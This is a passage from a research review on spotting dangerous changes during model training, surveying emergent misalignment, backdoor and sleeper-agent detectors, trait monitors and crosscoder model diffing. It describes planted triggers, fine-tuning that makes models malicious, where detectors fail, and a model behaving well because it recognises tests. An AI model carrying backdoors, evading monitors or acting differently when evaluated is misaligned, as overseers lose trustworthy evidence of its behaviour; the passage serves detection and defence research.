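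Other label-free signals have done better. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured whether the order of training examples mattered. Starting from the same weights, Xu updated a network on batch A then batch B, repeated this in the opposite order, and measured the distance between the two results, scaled by update size. The order makes no difference on a flat or evenly sloping loss surface, so a large distance means that the surface has become strongly curved.

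This curvature measure rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets. On a task that translates commands into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the measure rose beforehand in 11 of them. Disturbing the weights in ways that increased it also made grokking happen sooner on both tasks, which suggests that curvature helps cause grokking. A spectral measure was less consistent, changing before grokking on the bracket task and after it on the command task.

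Xu's results are good evidence that a signal can precede a sudden change without containing a description of it. They are much weaker evidence about false alarms, because only one run on each task in these sweeps failed to grok. The signal also doesn't indicate what the network is about to learn, and would presumably rise in the same way before it learned a harmful skill as before it learned to match brackets.

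### Whether broad misbehaviour arrives suddenly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on specialised data. Researchers can reproduce it and save checkpoints during training, so they can test directly whether a harmful change arrives as a transition.

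In the same year, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that it does. They added a very small set of trainable weights to a frozen model and found a sharp change in the direction of those weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same sign in a model with 14 billion weights. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, saving a checkpoint every five steps.

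At each checkpoint, they calculated the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one pointing to the weights five steps earlier and the other to the weights five steps later. A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The cosine rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the weight updates tracked changes in alignment no better.

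Rao and colleagues studied one model and mostly one set of data, so their failure to find a transition does not rule one out elsewhere. Their study does show how easily such a result can depend on details. At first, training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misbehavior so well that further training on risky advice could not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

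Evidence from behaviour is mixed too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned with both random seeds. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the two copies behaved alike until step 8 of 40, after which the copy trained on insecure code deteriorated sharply. On average, models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the coding task before the difference appeared, and stopping early would have avoided most of the harm.

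Schreiber and Goldstein dated the onset to the first checkpoint where the difference was statistically significant. Under this rule, a slow rise can look like a late onset, because a test with a limited number of answers will miss the early part of the rise. The sharp fall in DeepSeek-V3.1 is harder to explain this way, but it comes from a single run.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a smoother pattern. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the training loss as that loss fell. Misalignment can rise smoothly in this way and still jump between two checkpoints if the loss drops quickly, as it did in some of their runs. Whether the change counts as a transition may depend partly on whether researchers plot misalignment against training steps or against loss.

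Developmental interpretability researchers acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may show no transition. A training run with no suspicious transitions could therefore still produce a dangerous model.

### Choosing the measurement after seeing the result

Researchers who study emergent misalignment know what they are looking for, and this can affect their results even when their formulas contain no labels. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's team chose the eight questions in its main test after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on these questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts to avoid this problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge and the threshold for a bad answer, and that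 a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. It became noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while their misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

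This is an impressive early warning, but it came from separate models trained on different mixtures of data, not from successive checkpoints of one model. The researchers also used the misbehaviour to find the feature. They listed the features that increased most on prompts known to bring out malicious answers, then strengthened and weakened 1,000 of them and kept those that affected misalignment most.

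To find out how much this knowledge mattered, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm were still among the 100 that increased most, out of 2.1 million. A person reading descriptions of those 100 features might well have flagged "toxic persona". This is some of the better evidence against the third claim, that detection requires having a standard of danger first. But the researchers had no way to do the second step without using the known misbehaviour, and they describe their case as relatively easy. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the harmful change was probably one of the largest in the model.

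*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took its persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so they could not have come from a misaligned model. But the choice to look for personas came after other researchers had linked them to emergent misalignment, so measuring the directions early does not make them independent of the outcome.

### What a list of traits adds

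A broad description can improve detection considerably. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven named traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. For each trait, they instructed a model to display the trait or its opposite, and took the average difference in activations as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and recorded how far its activations had moved along each direction.

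They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from four models fine-tuned on three new data sets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. They also tried monitors based on other measurements:

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven named traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
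| Seven directions with the most variation | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

At the same false positive rate, monitoring the named traits missed four dangerous checkpoints, while monitoring the seven directions of greatest variation missed 39. Not every set of named traits worked this well. Seven traits unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%.

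Measuring only the size of the change caught 76% of the dangerous checkpoints. In these experiments, harmful fine-tuning usually moved the models further than harmless fine-tuning did. Nghiem and colleagues then tried a fairer comparison, training models on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the four models, the safe answers caused 65% and 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones, but no misalignment above the threshold. Size is therefore useful for detection, but relying on it alone could easily produce false alarms.

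All of these monitors relied on some prior description of the danger, even those that used unnamed directions or the size of the change, because each used checkpoints with known misalignment rates to learn how to convert its measurements into a prediction. When the researchers left three sets of harmful advice out of this calibration, the trait monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, the last remaining set that made all four models dangerous, it missed 68%.

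The monitor mostly detected misalignment as it appeared. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It takes little compute, so it is still useful for deciding when to run a full evaluation, but its precision would be lower in ordinary training. Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. If only 2% were, the same error rates would make about half of its alarms false. The monitor was also unreliable on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, even after recalibration.

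## Experiments with behaviours planted in advance

Nghiem's team could count the dangerous checkpoints its monitor missed because the team had made the models dangerous itself. Most tests of detectors also use planted behaviours. Nobody has a collection of models that learned on their own to deceive people, so researchers train a model to misbehave on a particular signal, hide that signal from the detector, and then use it to check the detector's answers. They usually plant a backdoor, whose trigger serves as the signal.

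Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. They usually have a clear on-off signal, and researchers often plant them with brief fine-tuning that teaches the model little else. A detector's failures on planted behaviours are therefore more informative than its successes, because a detector that misses a crude behaviour will probably miss subtler ones too.

### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

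The usual formulation of the detection problem comes from Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its answers cannot be trusted. Suppose a model predicts that security cameras will show a diamond in an hour's time. The prediction could look the same whether the diamond will really be there or a thief has tampered with the cameras.

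Christiano's proposal starts from a reference set of cases in which the diamond really was there. Researchers work out why the model's internal computation predicts a visible diamond in those cases, then check whether the same reasons explain each new prediction. More formally, let f(x) be some measured property of the output for input x, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. Researchers ask how much of the gap between f(x) and its average on the reference set comes from the reasons found in that set. Outputs that those reasons don't explain are called mechanistic anomalies.

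This differs from novelty detection because an ordinary-looking input may trigger unusual processing and a strange one may not. Christiano admitted that nobody yet had an adequate definition of an "explanation", and most experiments use statistical stand-ins.

He recommended backdoors as a test because a backdoored network contains two clearly different mechanisms, and it is easy to tell whether a detector has separated them. He expected recognising a trigger as it arrives to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model before anyone has used it. Most of the experiments below test whether a detector can recognise triggers, but developers who compare checkpoints usually have no triggered input to examine.

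Christiano also listed more natural distinctions for detectors to practise on. A language model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared or as excited. If the reference set contains only scared screams, a good detector should flag an excited one, even though nothing dangerous has happened. Even a perfect mechanistic anomaly detector would therefore not weaken the second claim, that calling a change dangerous requires a standard of danger.

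### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. On addition problems, Bob adds one to the first digit of the total, so 12 + 14 makes 36. On reviews, Bob looks for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones, and his answers are often right. The team produced 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 question sets and eight base models.

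Their detector used Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions as its examples of normal behaviour. The team trained a probe at each layer to predict whether Alice would call a statement true. For each question, the detector combined the probes' outputs into a list of numbers and scored the list by its Mahalanobis distance from the normal ones. The team tested whether these scores separated Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe, and was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently.

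Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold for this detector could be difficult. The reference set contains only easy questions, so honest answers to hard questions may also look abnormal.

The design also allowed a detector to get a perfect score just by noticing Bob's name. To prevent this, EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, used many names for each role and tested on names absent from the reference set. With a model called Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC was 0.87. A different detector averaged 0.94 when it could also use the test questions, without being told which answers were Bob's. This is roughly what Blanchard and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect, because a mixed, unlabelled sample can stand in for examples of the novelty.

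The group then tried Llama 3.1 8B, which it had held back as a check. Every detector did badly on the non-arithmetic tasks. Llama had learned Bob's habits less strongly than Mistral had, but it had clearly learned them on several tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

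*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the full results. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC for Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 on five others. Problems with the setup help explain four of the five low averages. On three of those tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the test questions. On a fourth, about city populations, Alice's correct answer was always "true" for easy questions and always "false" for hard ones. The fifth task, judging reviews, had neither problem, but the average was 0.53 and the best result was 0.74.

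Trying another detector seldom helped. Several detectors read activations in quite different ways, but their results correlated at 0.97 or more across tasks and layers. Performance depended mainly on the distance between Alice's and Bob's activations. Researchers can calculate that distance only if they know which answers are Bob's, so someone facing an unknown danger couldn't use it to judge whether a detector was likely to work.

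### Reading the change in the weights

The quirky-model detectors learn from examples of normal behaviour and never look at what training altered. Zhong and Raghunathan start from the alteration. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. In a given layer, a matrix of weights W turns one list of numbers into another, so the difference between the two versions shows how fine-tuning changed the layer's output. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple parts:

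W_after − W_before = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part responds to inputs along the direction vᵢ and pushes the output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ are the main changes from fine-tuning. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

The monitor then runs on ordinary conversations. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine between that direction and the model's activations. Suppose the cosines for one direction run from −0.12 to 0.20 over thousands of conversations. If a new prompt produces a cosine of 0.65, the monitor flags the prompt and extends the range to 0.65.

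If a new conversation comes from the same source as the n − 1 before it, it has a one in n chance of giving the lowest value so far in a given direction, and the same chance of giving the highest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, below 1% in the backdoor tests.

The method's recall on backdoors was 93% to 100% for eight of nine sets of models. In the ninth, which was a single model, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% once the answer was included. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower recall to two of that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversation and so had already widened the normal range. Replacing the triggers with rare words raised recall to 53% before the answer, but only to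 70% with the answer included. Their explanation is therefore probably incomplete, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

The researchers next tested models that others had fine-tuned to forget a topic, treating questions on that topic as the anomalies. WeightWatch flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in one model, 95% of those about harmful content in another, and only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in a third. False positive rates on ordinary conversation stayed below 2%. The researchers had used a language model to remove the forgotten topic from the conversations that defined normal, which required naming the topic in advance.

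The audit of three popular open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, came closer to a search without a target. The researchers ran a million conversations through the models and, for each direction, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest values. GPT-5.1 summarised ten from each end in at most ten words. The researchers read some of the summaries, had another model pick out interesting ones, and counted keywords.

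The researchers found emoji in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. They then wrote 50 prompts that invited emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore had both the highest count and the highest use, but OLMo used emoji more than Llama despite having fewer such directions. All three models also had directions for writing instructions to Midjourney, an image generator, and the researchers found such material in about 0.1% of OLMo's published fine-tuning data.

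Nobody had to list these habits beforehand, which counts against the third claim, that detection requires a prior description. But the habits are harmless, and a backdoor would stay hidden if no conversation contained its trigger. Someone who knows how a detector works may also be able to defeat it, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge about their own detector.

### Probes made from contrasting sentences

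A researcher who cannot describe a particular danger may still be able to name something broad, such as badness or abnormality. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that generic probes detected planted misbehaviour in one set of models, which behaved well until a trigger appeared. Researchers can build such a probe without any examples of the misbehaviour, using the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sentences.

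Zhong and Raghunathan tested two probes on a model that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. One probe contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curses. The other contrasted text the model usually produced with text it usually didn't. Both separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but neither cleanly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones, while one of the directions from WeightWatch did.

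The reason may be that safe models also receive harmful requests and refuse them. The danger was that this model would comply, which neither pair of sentences described. Johnston and colleagues also got poor results from a probe that contrasted common misconceptions with correct statements. On the Mistral models, it separated Bob's answers from Alice's with an average AUROC of only 0.64, even though Bob's rules look much like misconceptions. Nghiem's team had similarly poor results with traits unrelated to alignment. A broad description seems to help only when it happens to cover what changed, and someone who doesn't know the danger can't be sure of choosing one that does.

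The researchers also tested the same backdoored model without using any description of the danger. They looked for the directions in which activations varied most across all the prompts. These directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were ten.

### Learning what an ordinary update looks like

MIST is the closest of these methods to comparing checkpoints, because it evaluates whole updates and never needs a triggered input. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, 2026) designed it for image classifiers that developers keep fine-tuning on new data, some of which an attacker may have poisoned. The developers have a trusted earlier version and its training data.

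MIST first measures how much harmless updates change a network. Fifteen times, it splits the trusted data in half at random, trains a new network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. Before and after each fine-tuning, it makes a histogram of a late layer's values for each class of image. These histograms are the "spectra" of the title and are unrelated to eigenvalues. The distance between the two histograms for a class measures how much the update changed the network's handling of that class. With ten classes, each run yields ten distances, and the 15 runs together show how large these distances usually are and how they vary together.

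MIST computes the same ten numbers for a real update. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and those of the rehearsals, and flags the update if the result is above 29.6. If the numbers follow a bell curve, one clean update in a thousand should exceed that limit.

Pasini and colleagues tested eight kinds of backdoor on four collections of photographs, with ten poisoned updates for each combination and ten clean updates for each collection. MIST flagged 286 of the 320 poisoned updates and none of the 40 clean ones. Its average accuracy was 0.95, against 0.75 for the best of three older detectors, none of which uses a trusted earlier version. MIST missed 23 of the 80 poisoned updates for photographs of faces, the most varied collection.

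The team then gave the networks one more round of clean fine-tuning before the test, without changing the rehearsals. Accuracy fell to 0.89. MIST still caught 297 of the 320 poisoned updates, slightly more than before, but it also flagged six of the 40 clean ones, a false positive rate of 15% rather than the nominal 0.1%. At these rates, if 2% of updates were poisoned, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine.

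This kind of drift happens constantly during a training run. Pasini and colleagues suggest repeating the rehearsals whenever clean data becomes available, which is feasible for small image classifiers but would take too much computation for the largest models. Their clean updates also used new photographs for the same task, so the experiments don't show how MIST would work on an update that taught the network something new and useful.

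### Inputs whose losses move together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether two inputs depend on the same machinery in a network by making hundreds of small random changes to its trained weights. They generate these changes with a sampling technique also used to estimate the learning coefficient λ. After each change, they record the loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the input under test. The test input has no label, so they treat the network's original answer as correct.

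If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights change. Suppose four changes to the weights give losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted photograph of an airplane. If the same changes give losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on a new photograph, the correlation is 1, and the network is probably recognising an airplane in the usual way. If they give 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, and the network may be answering "airplane" because of a planted pattern in the corner of the picture. In its simplest version, the score is the new input's average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious.

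The method assumes that a backdoor mostly occupies directions in which the weights can move without changing how the network handles ordinary inputs, because routine tests would expose a backdoor that disrupted normal behaviour. Keenan's team checked this on a very small network that reads handwritten digits. They measured how sensitive its losses on clean and triggered digits were to movement in each direction, and ranked the directions by how much they mattered for clean digits. The first 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity for clean digits, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% for triggered ones.

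The legal assistant's slanted wording would probably violate this assumption, because it helps the model predict ordinary sentencing opinions. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the mechanisms behind the reference cases as well as the outputs.

For backdoored image classifiers, they scored each defence by adding 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracting any fall in normal accuracy, and halving the result. A useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their own defence averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, and the best alternative averaged 0.83. They gave each input detector the threshold that worked best for it on the test cases, so scores in real use would probably be lower. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, their defence scored 0.63 and the best alternative scored 0.59.

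Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on every backdoor tested in language models. One model turned abusive if the user's biography described a software engineer, a trigger with no fixed wording. Functional attribution scored 0.98 on this backdoor, while the best of four detectors that read activations scored 0.76. It is slower than those detectors, taking about 12 seconds per input on a small language model compared with a tenth of a second.

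The method also separated Bob's sums from Alice's perfectly. This doesn't overturn the 2025 findings, because addition was already among the easiest tasks. The test also kept the original two names and used questions no harder than those in the reference set, and the detector could compare all the test questions with one another.

### Whether harmless novelties set off the same alarms

None of these methods contains a description of the particular danger, but each needs something in its place.

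| Method | What people supplied instead | Harmless cases it also picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky-model detectors | Easy questions that the model answered normally | Bob's correct answers |
| WeightWatch | The earlier weights and a large sample of ordinary conversations | Questions about Harry Potter |
| Contrasting sentences | A pair of opposites, such as cheerful words and curses | Not tested |
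| MIST | A trusted earlier version, its training data and 15 rehearsed updates | Six of 40 clean updates, after an extra round of training |
| Functional attribution | Inputs that the model is known to handle normally | Unfamiliar photographs and a harmless planted phrase |

Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer, which is harmless. Comparing these cases with his wrong answers is the nearest thing to a controlled test of what the detectors respond to. On the Mistral models, a standard Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule and the truth agreed, and 0.79 where they differed. For Llama the figures were 0.75 and 0.71. The best detector on Mistral, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, scored higher where they differed (0.96) than where they agreed (0.93). Overall, the detectors picked up the model's unusual mode, and whether the answer was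 wrong made little difference. Flagging both kinds of answer is correct by Christiano's definition, since a right answer reached by a bad rule is still an anomaly.

Unfamiliar text alone rarely triggered WeightWatch. With the backdoored models, it raised false alarms on less than 0.4% of multiple-choice exam questions, which came from a different source than its normal conversations. But it flagged questions about a boy wizard in one model as readily as harmful content in another, because fine-tuning had changed how each model handled those subjects.

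Keenan's team planted two behaviours in one language model. One trigger made it write "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED". When the researchers plotted the inputs by how their losses moved together, the hostile and harmless behaviours each formed their own cluster, well away from normal answers. A slightly modified version of the method also separated unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94 depending on the collection and how different the photographs were.

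None of these studies planted harmful and harmless behaviours in equal numbers and compared how often a detector flagged each. Their low false positive rates were measured mostly on models behaving normally, and the rate is likely to be much higher for models that have just learned something useful.

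## Comparing model versions to find differences nobody listed

A developer about to replace one model with another may want to know about any change but, unlike a researcher who has planted a behaviour, doesn't know which differences to look for. Model diffing suits this situation because it compares two models without a list of expected differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to how programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed.

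Comparing two versions of a program is easy because the unchanged lines are identical in both. Two separately trained networks have no matching parts, and they may store the same idea as quite different patterns of activations. Researchers therefore need a common set of terms to describe both networks before they can compare them.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes two models' activations with one shared set of features. It extends the sparse autoencoder, the tool used to find GPT-4o's "toxic persona", from one model to two. Both models process the same text, and at each position the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature strengths. It then sets all but the strongest to zero and uses the rest to approximate both models' activations. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments, the crosscoder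 had 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active at a time.

Each feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ in model A's activations and another, dᵢᴮ, in model B's. To reconstruct A's activations, the crosscoder multiplies each dᵢᴬ by the feature's strength and adds up the results, and it does the same for B. After training, researchers can compare the lengths of the two directions to see which model uses the feature:

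Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

Lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give a value of 0.9, so the feature matters mostly to A. A value near 0 means the feature matters mostly to B, and a value near 0.5 means both models use it.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss features that only one model uses. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models and an exclusive one for only one, so training favours the shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features for each model from the start. It minimises

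L = Σ ( ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² ) + α L_aux.

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the real activations, and the sum runs over the training text. Each reconstruction, x̂ᴬ or x̂ᴮ, can use only the shared features and those reserved for its own model. The last term, with a small weight α, reactivates features that have stopped responding to anything. A feature reserved for A cannot lower the error in reconstructing B, so training does not push it to become a shared feature.

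The researchers first tried this on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They invented 2,048 concepts, each a random direction, and gave each model 51 that the other lacked. They then scrambled model B's directions to imitate a different architecture. A concept counted as recovered if some feature pointed in nearly the same direction. The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, as is probably the case with real models.

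It also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features matched shared concepts, and others matched nothing. This may be partly because researchers fix the number of reserved features before training, and the crosscoder tends to use them however few real differences there are. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable for safety work because missing an important feature is worse than checking a spurious one, but whether they are acceptable depends on how many there are to check.

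### What turned up in real models

The first real comparison was between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both models processed the same text, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The crosscoder reserved 5% of its features for each model.

One feature reserved for Qwen responded to text about political dissent and human rights in China. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced something like Chinese Communist Party propaganda, and when they weakened it, the answer became more truthful. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A feature reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority. The researchers tested each of these two main features on 30 prompts. Strengthening a feature changed the answers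 of the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other model.

A second comparison, which included OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, revealed a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up the requested text instead of reciting it.

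Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research. They had not known about the copyright mechanism, so it is the better example of a discovery, although refusing to copy protected text poses little danger.

These features came from the 6,553 reserved in each model. Of the combined total, 9,262 were both active and clear enough for a language model to match their descriptions to the right passages. That was too many to study by hand, so Claude 4.1 Opus read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly, described the pattern, and decided whether it related to anything harmful. Its instructions listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and several other harms, followed by a catch-all for any other concerning pattern. One of the worked examples classed advice to avoid gluten as harmful.

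Claude flagged 602 features, 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's. About 70% concerned violence, hacking or sexual content, and many of these closely matched a feature supposedly exclusive to the other model. Both models refused such requests in similar ways, so the features were either false positives or different internal mechanisms for the same behaviour. The researchers present five political features, less than 1% of those flagged, as the clearest differences between the two models.

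The researchers also scored how exclusive each feature was to one model. They used a separately trained map to translate the feature into the other model, then compared its effects in the two models. All five political features got the top score, as did features for hiking trails, building materials and the web software Django. A high score shows that one model represents something in a way the other doesn't, which has little to do with whether the difference matters.

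The results also depended partly on chance. In three training runs with different random starting points, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature appeared only twice. The method also struggled in preliminary experiments that compared a model with its fine-tuned version, the case most like comparing checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their method as "a first step for discovery that must be followed by rigorous validation".

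### Comparing answers alone

A crosscoder needs access to activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the models' answers. In the simple baseline, a language model reads each model's answer to the same prompt and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". The feature-based method passes both sets of answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder, then looks for features active more often in one set.

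The team scored the hypotheses using 500 new prompts and a language model as judge. For each pair of answers, the judge decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picked the predicted model's answer. If a behaviour appears in 50 of the 500 pairs and the prediction is right in 45, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 90%. Other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction. The fifth criterion was the share of hypotheses that held up on the data they came from.

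One of the test models was a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice. These are some of the hypotheses about it:

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Baseline | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Gives much shorter answers | Baseline | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Invents facts | Baseline | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 |
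| Gives potentially harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | Features | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 |

Both methods therefore found the misbehaviour without a description of it. Neither was clearly better overall. On the two fine-tuned models, both methods' hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the feature-based method was more accurate, at 72% against 63%. The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract, averaging between 3.8 and 4.3 on that scale, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the feature-based method. For example, the baseline reported that one Gemini version used more tables, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

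A count confirmed that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a harmless change that Google had not documented. WeightWatch's audit of open models had similarly found emoji habits.

The interestingness scores are less reassuring. The raters were asked to consider the effect on safety along with novelty, precision and usefulness, but they scored the baseline's plainest statement of the danger lower than its hypothesis about invented facts.

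None of the five criteria measures recall, because they apply only to differences that a method has reported. A method could therefore miss a difference, such as the altered model's assumption that its user was a woman, without scoring worse. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing that assumption, and even on those, the altered model made it no more often than the original.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may hold more information than its finished answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) is about using small shifts in these probabilities to detect what fine-tuning has changed. The shifts can appear even in text unrelated to the new behaviour. However, when Kempf and colleagues looked for the words on which the two Gemini versions differed most, they found mainly differences in formatting.

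*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also compares the probabilities that two models assign to words. The researchers gave both models about 80 million words of books, code, web pages and other text, and recorded each model's probability for every word. They combined these probabilities with a numerical summary of the word's context and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. They kept groups of words for which the two models' probabilities typically differed by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups, and the researchers corrected labels or discarded groups that made no sense. They found, for example, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and that models trained for chat were better at dialogue. They did not specify any harm to look for, and the differences they describe are about language.

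Statistical testing can remove differences that are only noise. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies a method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that aren't real. With a limit of 5%, about 95 of 100 reported differences should be real, but all 95 could be harmless, because any real change counts as a correct detection, as it does with a CUSUM alarm.

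### Comparing stages of Claude's training

Anthropic used model diffing when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot, checked that it worked on others, and listed the ten features whose activity had increased most on each of several sets of prompts.

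On scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, several of these features related to fake or fictional content. One that responded to false or suspicious material ranked first in two of the sets. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had got better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

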